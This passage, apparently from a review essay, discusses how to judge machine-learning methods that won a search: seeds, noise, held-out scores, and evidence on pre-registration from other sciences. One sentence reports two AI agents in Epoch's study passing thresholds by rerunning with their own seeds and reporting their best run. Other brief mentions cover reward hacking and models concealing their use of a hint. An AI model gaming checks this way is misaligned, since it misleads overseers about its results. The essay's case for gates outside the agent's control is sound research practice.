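Replacing each record score with an average from runs on fresh seeds also prevents a lucky score from blocking later improvements. In a loop that keeps whatever beats the best score so far, 700 useless changes would push that score about 3.1 standard deviations above its true value. A later change with a true gain of one standard deviation would then have only about a 2% chance of beating it.

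#### Evidence that gates help

The evidence is mixed, and little of it comes from training runs. In Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops, strict gates didn't help because they blocked too many useful changes. In a version of Karim and Keon's simulated laboratory where unusable candidates carried no penalty, adding one repeat measurement per round raised the simple rule's score from 7.79 to 7.95. But on data from two real proteins, every added repeat lowered the score at realistic noise levels.

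The differences between candidates explain this. In the artificial set, the ten best candidates span only 0.32 standard deviations of the noise, so a single reading often puts them in the wrong order. In the two protein sets, the ten best span 2.95 and 6.80 standard deviations, so one reading is usually enough. Repeated readings began to help only when the noise was about four times as high for one protein and about eight times as high for the other. A system that measures its noise first can therefore also work out whether it needs a gate.

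Repeating measurements of the leading candidates only at the end of a search recovers just part of what an agent loses by picking the wrong one. Karim and Keon took the campaigns of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that rarely repeated a measurement, and replaced its last four measurements with repeats of its three leading candidates. This recovered about 23% of what the agent had lost by naming the wrong candidate, and replacing the last two rounds recovered about 27%. By then the agent had measured dozens of candidates only once each, and a few extra measurements weren't enough to tell which was best.

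A gate also has to be outside the agent's control. An agent that can choose its own seeds and report its best run could pass almost any threshold by rerunning, as the two agents in Epoch's study did. A separate program should therefore choose the seeds, average all completed runs and withhold the test scores until the agent has committed to a method. It should also save the log so that readers can check how many runs the agent needed.

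## Whether pre-registration improves evidence: results from other sciences and the objections

A program that withholds test scores until an agent commits to a method forces the kind of commitment that human researchers make when they pre-register. Medicine, psychology and economics have used registration long enough for researchers to check whether it helps, which they have mostly done by comparing registered studies with unregistered ones. Teams were not randomly assigned to register, so the two groups may also differ in other ways.

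### Heart trials before and after the registry opened

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart treatments, including drugs and dietary supplements, that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute supported between 1970 and 2012. They chose large trials because researchers publish nearly all of them, so unpublished failures are unlikely to distort the comparison over time. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened during this period, in 2000.

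| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| Significant harm on the main outcome | 1 | 1 |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 18 (60%) | 16 (64%) |
| Benefit, where the main outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack | 7 of 13 | 1 of 21 |

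A move to harder targets does not seem to explain the drop. Many of the earlier trials had an easier target, such as lower blood pressure or a wider artery, but the drop is just as steep in the last row, which leaves out the easier targets and is counted from Kaplan and Irvin's lists of trials.

Results on other measures suggest how registration could have caused the difference. Before 2000, researchers could measure many things and choose the main outcome afterwards, and 7 of the 30 papers named no main outcome. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the registered one. If they had been free to make one of those measures the main outcome, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, almost the same share as before 2000. Switching outcomes could therefore account for the whole difference, although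 this doesn't prove that earlier researchers did it.

Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim, because much else changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care kept improving, which left less for new treatments to improve, and the institute took a larger part in running its trials. Since all of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, the data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of these changes. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had received their first funding before the registry existed, two of them in 1991. Many researchers must therefore have registered after their trials had begun, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of naming the main outcome before publication than about the effect of naming it before collecting any data.

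### Registered reports and ordinary registrations in psychology

The difference is about as large for registered reports, in which a journal accepts a study before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, checked the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

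A 96% success rate is hard to reach without selection. Even if psychologists' tests never missed a real effect and false hypotheses passed 5% of the time, about 96% of the hypotheses they tested would have to be true. Choi (2024), in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, reports a similar argument by Scheel and colleagues, and adds that research on psychology's actual record contradicts such optimistic assumptions. But the gap of 52 points probably overstates the format's effect, since researchers may choose it for ideas they doubt or for repeating other people's studies.

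A registered report also combines a fixed plan with a promise to publish, and the promise may matter more. Psychologists tested the effect of the plan alone by matching 193 studies that had earned a prize or badge for ordinary pre-registration with 193 unregistered studies on similar topics. The share of positive results was 69% in the registered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the registered studies, but the difference could be due to chance. The clearest difference was in sample size, with a median of 216 participants in the registered studies and 116 in the others. Choi cites this comparison as failing to show that registration prevents p-hacking or HARKing.

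However, the method may have hidden a real difference. For the registered studies, the researchers counted only results that matched a planned hypothesis, but for the unregistered ones they counted nearly every result, including minor ones that nobody had much reason to inflate. That would lower the share of positive results in the unregistered studies, and may be why it was 68% in this study and 96% in the comparison by Scheel and colleagues.

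Registration also can't do much if people ignore the plan. Choi cites an estimate that close to half of the registrations on the Open Science Framework never led to a publication, often because the researchers had found no clear positive result. Maziarz (2026), in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites another study in which reports of about half the registered psychology experiments omitted at least one planned hypothesis. Readers can spot a missing hypothesis by comparing a paper with its plan, but few do, and they have no paper to compare if the study is never published.

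The best-known paper reporting a benefit from pre-registration was retracted in 2024. In it, John Protzko and colleagues had reported in 2023 that pre-registration and other rigorous practices helped several laboratories produce highly replicable findings. According to Choi, critics objected that the team had defined replicability in an unusual way and had no comparison group working without these practices. The team also hadn't pre-registered its main claim about the practices. These concerns led to the retraction. Without a comparison group, the study could not have shown whether pre-registration helps, so its retraction isn't evidence that pre-registration fails.

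### Detailed plans in economics and short ones in medicine

Economists have looked for p-hacking more directly. If nobody selects results, p-values just below 0.05 should be about as common as p-values just above it. A surplus just below suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses or left out disappointing results. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) applied this and other tests to 15,992 results from randomized trials, reported in 314 articles in 15 leading economics journals. Of these articles, 83 described registered trials, and only 44 of those had a detailed analysis plan.

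Registration alone made no detectable difference to p-hacking. Trials with an analysis plan showed fewer signs of it around the 5% threshold, and so did registered trials whose researchers explained their choice of sample size. The main economics registry's required fields are brief, so an economist can register a trial without specifying most of the analysis. Brodeur and colleagues also counted a trial as registered if its entry predated the end of the trial, so some researchers may have registered after data collection began.

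Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might not last if journals made analysis plans compulsory. The economists who now write detailed plans may be more careful than those who don't, and a plan written only to satisfy a journal may be vague. They call their own study exploratory because, although they posted a plan before coding which trials had registered, they can't prove that they hadn't already run any analyses.

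In drug trials, a much shorter record seems to have been enough. In *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, Decker and Ottaviani (2023) analyzed 10,120 p-values for the main outcomes of 4,810 trials. All the trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, some only after they had started. Among the trials registered late, the number of results jumped at the 5% threshold. There was no such jump among trials registered on time, or for secondary outcomes in either group. The difference remained when they compared trials by the same sponsor, so differences in honesty between companies can't fully explain it. But a company might still register its more carefully run trials earlier.

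Few of these registrations included a full analysis plan, but researchers had to name the main outcome, which largely determines whether a drug trial counts as a success. A short plan may therefore work if it commits researchers to the choice they have the most reason to change.

The evidence for repeating a study on new data is stronger. Brodeur and colleagues describe a comparison of 15 effects in psychology that researchers had estimated both by pooling published studies and by running new, pre-registered replications in many laboratories. The pooled estimates were significantly larger in 12 cases, and about three times as large on average. We can't attribute the whole difference to registration, because the replications also had large samples and their organizers reported every result. A confirmation run in machine learning has the same advantages.

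### Does a prediction count for more than an explanation?

These mixed results raise the question of whether registration should help even in principle. Suppose the invented team says that mechanism 17 won because the baseline's learning rate falls too early. This explanation fits the gain of 0.022 equally well whether the team wrote it down before or after the runs. Some philosophers hold that only this fit matters, because evidence is a logical relation between a claim and the data, which doesn't depend on when somebody thought of the claim.

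The history of science gives this view some support. Astronomers knew of an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general relativity explained it, yet scientists still treated it as strong evidence for his theory. Many philosophers now ask whether the theorist used the data to build the theory, rather than which came first. Choi describes Alan Musgrave's puzzle about this approach. If one scientist builds a theory from two sets of data, and another arrives at the same theory from the first set alone, the second set would support only the second scientist's theory, although the two theories are identical.

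Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober answered in 2004 that timing matters because it helps show whether a theory is overfitted. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through almost any ten points, noise included, and will usually miss the eleventh by a wide margin. Somebody who fits a theory to all the data may have made this mistake without knowing it, while somebody who builds a theory from half the data and correctly predicts the other half probably hasn't. On this account, prediction has no special evidential value of its own, so it adds little if readers can check for overfitting in another way.

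Machine-learning researchers can usually check a method by measuring its performance on held-out data, so when they had the idea matters less than it does in psychology.

A prediction can also show whether someone has a reliable method. In an example by Patrick Maher, which Choi retells, Peter correctly predicts 99 random-looking coin flips, while Adel watches the same flips and writes them down. Both then predict that the next flip will be heads. We would trust Peter, who evidently knows something, and give Adel's prediction even odds. But Marc Lange, another philosopher, pointed out that if the 99 flips had strictly alternated heads and tails, we would trust both of them. A simple pattern leaves little room for fitting the data after the fact.

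Choi varies the example to show what a plan contributes. A researcher reports 20 flips that alternate perfectly, but the registered plan was for 35, and the researcher dropped the 15 that spoiled the pattern. Without the plan, readers would find the pattern convincing. Similarly, mechanism 17's gain looks more impressive to readers who don't know about the other 39 mechanisms.

An explanation fitted to existing results can still gain support from a new prediction. In the 19th century, the astronomer John Adams accounted for irregularities in the motion of Uranus by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Since he had chosen the planet to fit the irregularities, they did little to confirm Newton's theory of gravity. The discovery of Neptune did much more, because the theory could have failed that test. The invented team could test its explanation in the same way. If the baseline's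 learning rate falls too early, delaying the fall should give the baseline most of mechanism 17's gain. The test would take only a few runs, and the team's failure to pre-register the original search wouldn't matter.

### Whether a false claim would have failed

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. She calls such a test severe. Choi quotes a similar point from Ronald Giere, who held that facts built into a hypothesis "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis".

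Suppose the invented team's single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.008, the team knows the baseline's score exactly, and all forty mechanisms are useless. The best of the forty would still show a gain above 0.015 about 70% of the time. If the team then ran one useless mechanism and the baseline on ten new seeds each, it would see an average gain that large less than once in 10,000 tries. The same measured gain is therefore almost no evidence after the search but very strong evidence for the same claim after the confirmation run.

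A defender of the logical view can reply that the other 39 results are data too, and that a reader who considers them will reach the right conclusion without caring about dates. That seems correct if the reader has those results. Choi reports that the psychologist Daniël Lakens defends registration on this basis, as a way for others to judge how severe a test was. More generally, Choi argues that each of the main philosophical accounts of prediction gives its supporters a reason to want registration. These arguments show what a detailed plan could do if researchers followed it, but not how often researchers write or follow such plans. Choi accepts that registration will eventually need evidence from practice.

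### Weak theories and full disclosure

Some psychologists think registration addresses the wrong problem. Maziarz reports that Aba Szollosi and colleagues argue that a result's credibility depends on how well a theory explains the phenomenon, not on whether researchers used statistical tests correctly. If a theory is so vague that it could have predicted almost anything, registering one of its predictions doesn't improve the theory.

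This is true of explanations, and it applies to much of machine learning, where researchers often can't say in advance when a mechanism should help. But many claims about methods need no theory. "Mechanism 17 lowers the loss of this model by 0.01" is a claim about a measurement, and a team can test it well without knowing why it is true. Without a theory, only further experiments can show whether the mechanism will work in a larger model or on other data, and registration can't replace either the theory or those experiments.

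Mark Rubin objects that researchers can achieve the same thing without pre-registration by being open about their work. As Maziarz summarizes it, readers don't need to know whether a decision came before or after the data if the researchers can show their integrity in other ways. Rubin and Chris Donkin add that openly exploratory research may be more trustworthy in one respect, because researchers who don't claim to be testing a prediction have less reason to force a significant result.

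Lakens agrees that there are other ways to prevent bias, but values registration because outsiders can check it. They can check a plan only if it is specific. Rubin has since argued that registration helps readers judge a test's severity only when researchers may not depart from the plan. Lakens allows some departures, for example when an unforeseen event makes the planned study impossible or an assumption behind the planned analysis proves false. A machine-learning team in that position can avoid this disagreement by reporting both the planned result and the revised one, which usually takes little extra work once the runs exist.

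Rubin's case is stronger in machine learning than in psychology because an automatic log can show readers how many runs a team tried, although the team can still leave some out. Published code and data also let other people rerun the test without trusting anyone's record.

### Fixed plans and discovery

Registration might also discourage the unplanned work that leads to new ideas. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* gives the example of a 2019 study of a language model trained on many languages. The researchers found that what the model learned in one language carried over to others, even some with a different script, and most easily between languages of a similar type. The skeptic in the dialogue asks how they could have foreseen these findings, or even known which differences between languages would be interesting.

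The supporter replies that exploratory work needn't be registered, and that researchers could relabel a planned study as exploratory when it takes an unexpected turn. That answers the objection in principle, but the skeptic also worries that if registered papers seem more trustworthy and are easier to publish, supervisors will steer students toward safe predictions. The supporter says this bias would be welcome. But it could hold back machine learning, where many useful methods come from open-ended trial and error, such as Abu Ayyash's discovery that two ways of marking word positions work better together.

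The skeptic also doubts that registration would make failures more useful. A single registered failure proves little, because a team would have to try every setting to show that a mechanism can't help, whereas one success is enough to show that it can. A researcher who has publicly predicted success may also work harder to find it.

Successes and failures differ less in usefulness when the claim is narrow. For example, a developer with a similar model can use Yadav's registered null result, even though it doesn't show that generated pictures never help. Vague claims such as "attention helps" are almost impossible to refute, so a plan is most useful when it replaces them with claims that a result could refute.

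### Registered designs chosen for novelty

Maziarz argues that registration wouldn't solve the problem even if every team wrote and followed a perfect plan. Journals prefer new and surprising results, and results often depend on small design choices. Teams therefore have a reason to engage in what Maziarz calls "pre-hacking", which is registering designs that differ from earlier ones in the hope of getting a different answer.

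One of Maziarz's examples is the choice of placebo. Some older allergy drugs cause a dry mouth, so patients who get a sugar pill may notice that they aren't taking the drug. A placebo that also dries the mouth could make the control group respond more strongly, which would shrink the drug's apparent benefit. A researcher who wants a large effect could choose the sugar pill, register that choice and follow the plan exactly. The p-value would be valid for that experiment, but the result would still depend on a choice that favors the drug.

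Even without such choices, a field can produce false positives that no team is responsible for. If 20 teams each run one registered test of a useless treatment, we should expect one significant result at the 5% level. A public registry helps because it lets readers find the other 19 tests. Maziarz doubts that this is enough, since results from different designs vary by more than chance, and counting studies doesn't correct for that.

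Machine-learning researchers have just as much room to choose a favorable design. *Position* describes a study of methods for predicting how long patients will survive, in which the ranking depended on the datasets, the score and the way of averaging the results. With suitable choices, almost any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank. Two teams could therefore register opposite predictions and each choose benchmarks that confirm its own.

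Maziarz argues from incentives and from evidence that results are fragile, which shows what competing teams could do but not how often they do it. Different designs can also be useful if every team reports its results, because readers then learn how much the answer depends on the design. One remedy Maziarz suggests is multiverse analysis, which Bell and colleagues brought to machine learning. A psychologist may need new participants for each alternative design, whereas a machine-learning team can often rerun a small model on ten benchmarks overnight.

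### What carries over when reruns are cheap

Both *Position* and Lange and colleagues point out that exploratory work often passes for confirmatory, and registration could help with this. In the papers Lange and colleagues surveyed, researchers often described results as "as expected", though they had rarely said beforehand what they expected. A dated note with one sentence per prediction would show readers which results the researchers had actually predicted. It would take a few minutes to write and wouldn't restrict what the team tried next.

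The lesson about detail should also apply to machine learning. An experiment can easily produce dozens of scores, so naming the main one in advance should help for the same reason it seems to help in drug trials. The label "pre-registered" should mean little by itself, as it did in the economics journals. Readers also need to know whether the plan fixed the choices that could have changed the result, and whether the team reported everything in it.

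These figures don't carry over to machine learning. The falls in positive results, from 57% to 8% and from 96% to 44%, reflect how medicine and psychology select and publish results, and they can't show how much registration improves any one estimate. A heart trial may take years and thousands of patients, so readers often have to judge it without a second trial, which makes a trustworthy record of the plan valuable. A team with a small model can do a confirmation run instead.

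For similar reasons, *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* concludes that registration is less urgent where experiments are easy to repeat and false positives do little harm. It proposes requiring registration only for confirmatory work in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medical or legal decisions. A rule that researchers must register before the data exist would also prevent most language papers from being registered, because few introduce new datasets. The supporter in the dialogue answers that the rule would encourage researchers to build new test sets, which would also help with overfitting to old ones.

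The dialogue's conclusion assumes that the field corrects its mistakes quickly, which isn't always true. The claims about new optimizers showed that a badly tuned baseline can go unnoticed in many papers. Reruns that take little compute help only if somebody does them and checks the baseline.

Reruns are also expensive for some teams. The dialogue suggests that registration may be worth requiring for training very large language models, since other teams can't easily repeat the training and a failed run wastes a great deal of computing. A developer who can afford only one such run is in much the same position as the organizers of a heart trial. Nobody is likely to repeat the experiment soon, so a detailed plan posted before the run starts may be readers' best protection.

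## How to judge a method that survived a search

Most readers first see a method after the search is over, when it is too late to ask for a pre-registered plan. They have a paper, perhaps some code, and a claim that one mechanism beats a baseline. The table lists eight things to check, in order. The first checks show whether the gain could be luck, and the later ones show whether the comparison was fair, how far the gain extends and why it occurs.

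| Check | Where to look | What to assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number tried | Methods section, ablation tables, appendix, code, statement of computing used | About 100 mechanisms |
| Noise floor | Error bars and their captions, appendix on seeds | Differences as small as those between seeds in similar studies are ties |
| Whether the scores that chose the method are also the reported scores | Description of the data splits and of how the team picked settings and checkpoints | They are the same scores |
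| Confirmation runs | Results for the final method, with the seeds used | There were none |
| Matched tuning | Lists of settings tried for the baseline and the new method | The baseline got less tuning |
| Other scales and data | Main results, limitations section | The gain holds only for the size and data tested |
| Independent replication | Later papers that use the method, public leaderboards | Nobody has tried |
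| A tested explanation | Analysis section, any dated plan | The explanation came after the result |

These defaults are pessimistic because a team that has done one of these things usually has good reason to report it. But conference papers are short (NeurIPS allowed nine pages in 2026), so readers should search the appendix and the code before applying the defaults.

### Estimating the number tried

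If a paper doesn't report how many candidates the team tried, readers can often find a lower and an upper limit. They can find the lower limit by counting the candidates the paper shows. Suppose an ablation table has 12 variants and an appendix lists four learning rates. The team tried 15 candidates if it tested the three extra rates only on the winner, and 48 if it tested every rate on every variant.

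The computing budget limits how many mechanisms a project could have tried. With 2,000 GPU-hours and five GPU-hours per run, a project could have done at most 400 full runs, or tested about 130 mechanisms with three seeds each. A team that screened its ideas in shorter runs could have tried more. The published code may also help with the estimate, since a configuration named "run 417" suggests hundreds of others.

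A registered plan doesn't always show how much searching came before it. A researcher may test fifteen versions of a prompt and then honestly register one. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* therefore includes a template in which researchers report how many versions they explored, which models they tested during development and whether early results shaped the hypotheses.

A rough estimate of the number of mechanisms tried is usually enough, because the best score expected from luck rises slowly with that number. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and each mechanism gets three seeds, the best of 60 useless mechanisms shows an average gain of 0.67 points, and the best of 120 shows 0.74. For the same reason, 100 is a reasonable default: the best of 100 useless mechanisms is about 2.5 standard errors above the average, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2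 above.

Readers can also calculate how many useless mechanisms a team would have to try for the best one to show a given gain by luck. With the same noise, we would expect the best of about 200 to show a gain of 0.8 points averaged over three seeds. With ten seeds, it would take more than a million, so the exact number tried would hardly matter. This calculation covers only luck in the training runs, so it can't rule out that the team gradually fitted its method to a test set that all the runs shared.

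### Which kinds of noise the error bars cover

Many error bars show only how much a score would change with different test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first compared training recipes with one run each. When it repeated a recipe with new seeds, the variance between training runs was roughly twice the variance from the choice of questions.

A noise floor measured with several seeds may still miss some sources of variation. To measure the noise in the Three-Phase Transformer, Abu Ayyash trained five small models with different starting weights but the same order of training data. The estimate is also imprecise with few seeds. With three, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

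Noise also depends on the benchmark. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly even when only the starting weights changed, but it was relatively stable on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. A noise floor measured on one benchmark therefore can't be applied to another.

Some papers are easier to judge because they report how much their results vary between runs. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study of adapting image-and-language models, uses a single run for every number in its ablation tables. But the researchers also retrained their main configuration with two more seeds and found a standard deviation that averaged 28% of the score. They advise readers to treat differences below about one point on a single dataset as ties.

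When large models are too expensive to train twice, teams often use small ones to measure how much scores vary between training runs. *ReScraper* (2026), a paper on cleaning web pages for training data, trained five 400-million-parameter models on its own method's output and five on a rival's. Its lowest score was 0.148 and the rival's highest was 0.145, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap at that size. Readers still have to assume that larger models' scores vary about as much.

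*Signal and Noise* (2025) instead proposes measuring how much the score varies across the last few checkpoints of one run, which needs no extra training. This captures fluctuations late in training, but not chance differences between runs.

### Finding out which scores the team reported

A paper may have a held-out set and still report scores that were used to choose the winner. Readers should look for phrases such as "best checkpoint" or "best seed" and check which data the choice was based on. A second round of testing can have the same problem. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, the finalists' scores on fresh seeds are still selection scores, because they determined which reward from each search went on to the final evaluation.

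One way to avoid the problem is to report every seed's winner instead of only the best one. *Selection Policies for Equal-Byte Mixed-Precision Quantization of Small Language Models* (2026) compares ways of compressing a model. The researchers ran their search with ten seeds and averaged the ten winners' scores on text that was not used to choose them.

### Tuning, scale and other people's results

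Readers can check whether a new method and its baseline were tuned equally by comparing the settings tried for each. For AdamW, the usual baseline optimizer, *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) names nine groups of settings that researchers should tune, from the learning rate to the batch size. If a paper lists a range of values for the new method but uses "default settings" for the baseline, part of the gain will probably disappear once the baseline is tuned as well.

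Giving both methods the same settings doesn't solve this. In *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control*, Zhu (2026) studied distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Some distillation methods train the small model on every token, and others train it on only the 5% of tokens that a rule selects. Researchers usually compare these methods at one shared learning rate. Zhu found that training on every token beat one selective method by 10.1 points at one rate and by 5.1 points at half that rate.

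Both methods did best at the lower learning rate, but Zhu had no separate validation data for choosing a rate, and so doesn't present 5.1 points as the gap after fair tuning. The figures show only how much the gap depends on the learning rate, which most papers never vary. A table of each method's results at several learning rates would let readers see this dependence. Readers also need to know whether all the runs were equally long. In Zhu's first version, the gap appeared to change by a factor of 5.2 instead of 2.0 because some runs were one-eighth as long as the others.

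A method's gain may not shrink in larger models, though it did for the optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested. In a follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a modified version of Muon was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and its lead grew with longer training. It also reached a lower loss than AdamW at 8 billion parameters, though the researchers chose the settings for both of those runs by hand.

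A gain found at several scales is more convincing than a gain found at one, because each additional scale tests it again. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) write in *SERA*, a project on training coding agents, that they checked their findings with several seeds and with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to results at different scales. It helps to check which comparisons got the extra runs, since these may cover a paper's main result but not its ablations.

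Results on other data matter most when a method might fail in rare situations. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) uses the formula (1 − r)^N for the chance that N independent tests all miss a problem that occurs in a share r of cases. For example, 100 tests have a 37% chance of missing a problem that occurs in 1% of cases.

Another team can replicate a result by rerunning the original code or by reimplementing the method and testing it on its own models. Rerunning the code exposes mistakes in the reported numbers, but it also repeats any luck if the seeds are the same. Reimplementing and retesting the method, as Narang and colleagues did with changes to the Transformer, is a much harder test.

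Rerunning a paper's code and rebuilding its method from the text can both fail for reasons unrelated to whether the method works. *REFORMS*, a reporting checklist (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), describes a journal issue whose editors spent 13 months trying to rerun the code for 12 papers and succeeded with seven. It also cites a researcher who tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone and failed with 93. One failed attempt to rebuild a method is therefore weak evidence against it, unless the method's inventors have checked the rebuilt version.

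### Whether the explanation passed a test

A gain can be real even if the explanation for it is wrong. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained language models on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before training them on ordinary text. The benefit persisted in larger models, but the idea that the sequences teach something like grammar did not hold up. The paper suggests that the sequences help models retrieve earlier text word for word, though the evidence for this is less consistent than the evidence for the gain. In the most carefully repeated setting, retrieval improved with only two of three seeds.

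A good test of an explanation removes the supposed cause and keeps everything else the same. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied language models that gave wrong answers because of a misleading hint, and asked whether they used the hint again when explaining those answers. One model had a pattern of internal activity that revealed the hint almost perfectly. Altering that pattern affected the explanation more than a comparable random change did, which suggested that the model was using the hint. But altering a pattern fitted the same way to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the hint, produced 61% to 76% of the effect.

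The equivalent for a new layer would be a version with the same number of parameters and a random structure. If the random version does nearly as well, the special structure isn't the reason for the gain. Readers should also count the explanations the team tested. Eftekharizadeh points out that researchers who drop one test after another until one succeeds are conducting a search.

Aguilar Martín used a series of such tests to study why language models failed at a task. The models had to write a program that imitated a simulated world, and they never worked out a rule that applied only inside a two-dimensional region. Aguilar Martín made eight changes, each aimed at one possible cause, such as the region's curved edge or too few examples around it. The models still failed after seven of the changes, and the eighth turned out not to be a meaningful test. When the models were told the region's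 shape and location, they worked out the one missing number in all 20 trials, so their difficulty was in finding the region. Only one of the eight changes had a prediction recorded in advance, so the study is careful but exploratory.

### A plan beforehand and fresh data afterwards

To judge whether a method won by luck, readers can check whether the team fixed its plan before the runs and whether it scored the winner on data not used in the search.

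| | Winner scored on selection data | Winner scored on fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed plan | Low confidence: a lead worth testing | Fairly high confidence: a fair estimate of the gain, if the team reports every confirmation run |
| Plan fixed before the runs | Low to fairly high confidence, depending on the number tried and the noise | High confidence: a fair estimate, and a record that shows whether any tests are missing |

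Fresh data should count for more than pre-registration, because the winner of a pre-registered sweep may still have been lucky. If the sweep runs forty mechanisms with one seed each, its winner is little more than a candidate for further testing, whereas the result of a sweep of four mechanisms with ten seeds each is nearly as good as a confirmation run.

The plan matters more for detecting missing results. It lets readers compare the paper with the list of registered tests, so they don't have to trust that the team didn't run five confirmations and report the best. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) kept legal questions in its main analysis, although the team had expected to leave them out, because removing them would have deleted one of five registered tests just before the team read the result. The original reason for leaving them out was also out of date, because a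 problem that had once excluded most legal answers now affected only about 2% to 5%.

Even a planned study with fresh data can reach a false conclusion if it measures the wrong thing. For *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, the researchers registered a flawed score before collecting any data, and the score passed three rounds of confirmation before they corrected it. They now recommend checking the score before confirmation begins.

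### Paper A and Paper B

Two hypothetical papers show how the grid works. In both, single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the calculations use normal approximations.

Paper A tried 60 mechanisms without a plan, using three seeds for each, and reports that the best one beat the baseline, which also had three seeds, by 0.8 points. The gain has a standard error of 0.41, which would give a p-value of 0.05 if this were the only comparison. But if all 60 mechanisms were useless, the best would still show a gain of 0.67 on average, and would reach 0.8 or more about one time in three, so the result is little evidence that the chosen mechanism works.

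The team then trains the winner and the baseline with ten fresh seeds each and finds a gain of 0.5 points. The standard deviation across seeds is also 0.5 points, so the standard error of the gain is 0.5 × √(2/10), or 0.22, and the p-value is about 0.025. The p-value needs no correction for the 60 mechanisms, because the new runs played no part in choosing the winner. The team should report 0.5 as its estimate. Averaging all 13 seeds would give 0.57, which is biased upward because the winner was chosen partly for its luck on the first three.

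Paper B registered four mechanisms, with ten seeds for each and for the baseline. The best gain is 0.6 points, with a p-value of about 0.007, or 0.03 after a Bonferroni correction.

| | Paper A's confirmation run | Paper B's registered sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gain | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| p-value | 0.025 | 0.03 (corrected for four mechanisms) |
| 95% interval | 0.06 to 0.94 | 0.04 to 1.16 (widened for four mechanisms) |
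| Average inflation from choosing the winner | None | Up to 0.16 |
| Mechanisms tried | 60 | 4 |
| Training runs in total | 203 | 50 |

The two results are about equally strong. Each makes it fairly likely that the mechanism helps, but neither shows whether the gain is large enough to matter.

Readers of Paper A need to know whether the reported confirmation run was the only one. If Paper A had tested five finalists and reported the best, a Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value to about 0.13. Paper A may also have missed a better mechanism, since three seeds are too few to rank 60 candidates reliably. Readers of Paper B need to know how it chose its four mechanisms, because it may have chosen them after unreported runs. Paper B's estimate of 0.6 is also probably a little high.

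Neither paper shows that the baseline was well tuned, that the gain would appear in a larger model, or why the gain occurs. Some of the gain may also come from luck in the choice of test questions, unless the teams used new ones, as Hu and Tang did.

A repeat could easily fail even if the mechanism works. If the true gain is 0.5 points, a repeat with ten seeds per condition has about a 61% chance of reaching significance. For an 80% chance, a team would need 16 seeds per condition.

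### Reading failed mechanisms

*Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter et al., 2024) defines a negative result as a failure to show that a method performs significantly better than existing ones. By this definition, a useful mechanism tested with too few seeds can produce a negative result, just as a useless one can, so readers need to know how large a gain the test could have detected.

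In Paper A's search, which used three seeds per mechanism, a mechanism with a true gain of 0.5 points had only a 23% chance of beating the baseline significantly, even without a correction for multiple comparisons. An 80% chance required a true gain of about 1.1 points. The other 59 mechanisms may therefore include several as good as the winner. With ten seeds each, a true gain of about 0.6 points would be enough for an 80% chance.

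Lehmann and Vahdati report that their study of models that revise their own harnesses had an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 6.5 points. The gain of 2.8 points on new games wasn't significant, but the study could easily have missed a real gain of that size, so the result doesn't show that revision is useless.

Zhu's study shows how a null result can change with more data. One selective method updates its choice of tokens as the small model learns, and Zhu asked whether this makes it more sensitive to the learning rate. With three to five seeds per setting, the estimated difference was 3.6 points (p = 0.25). With 12 seeds, it was 3.8 points (p = 0.035). The estimate barely changed, but a reader who saw only the first result could have concluded there was no effect.

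Teams can avoid uninformative failures by checking the noise before running the full experiment. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) used a small trial to predict the width of its confidence interval, and went ahead with the full experiment only if half that width was smaller than the difference between the outcomes the experiment was meant to distinguish.

Too little tuning is the other common reason for a misleading failure. Readers should check how many settings the study tried for the failed mechanism, and whether its runs crashed or finished without improvement, since a lower learning rate might fix a crash. A failure is good evidence against a mechanism if the mechanism was tuned separately and the interval around its measured effect rules out any gain large enough to be useful.

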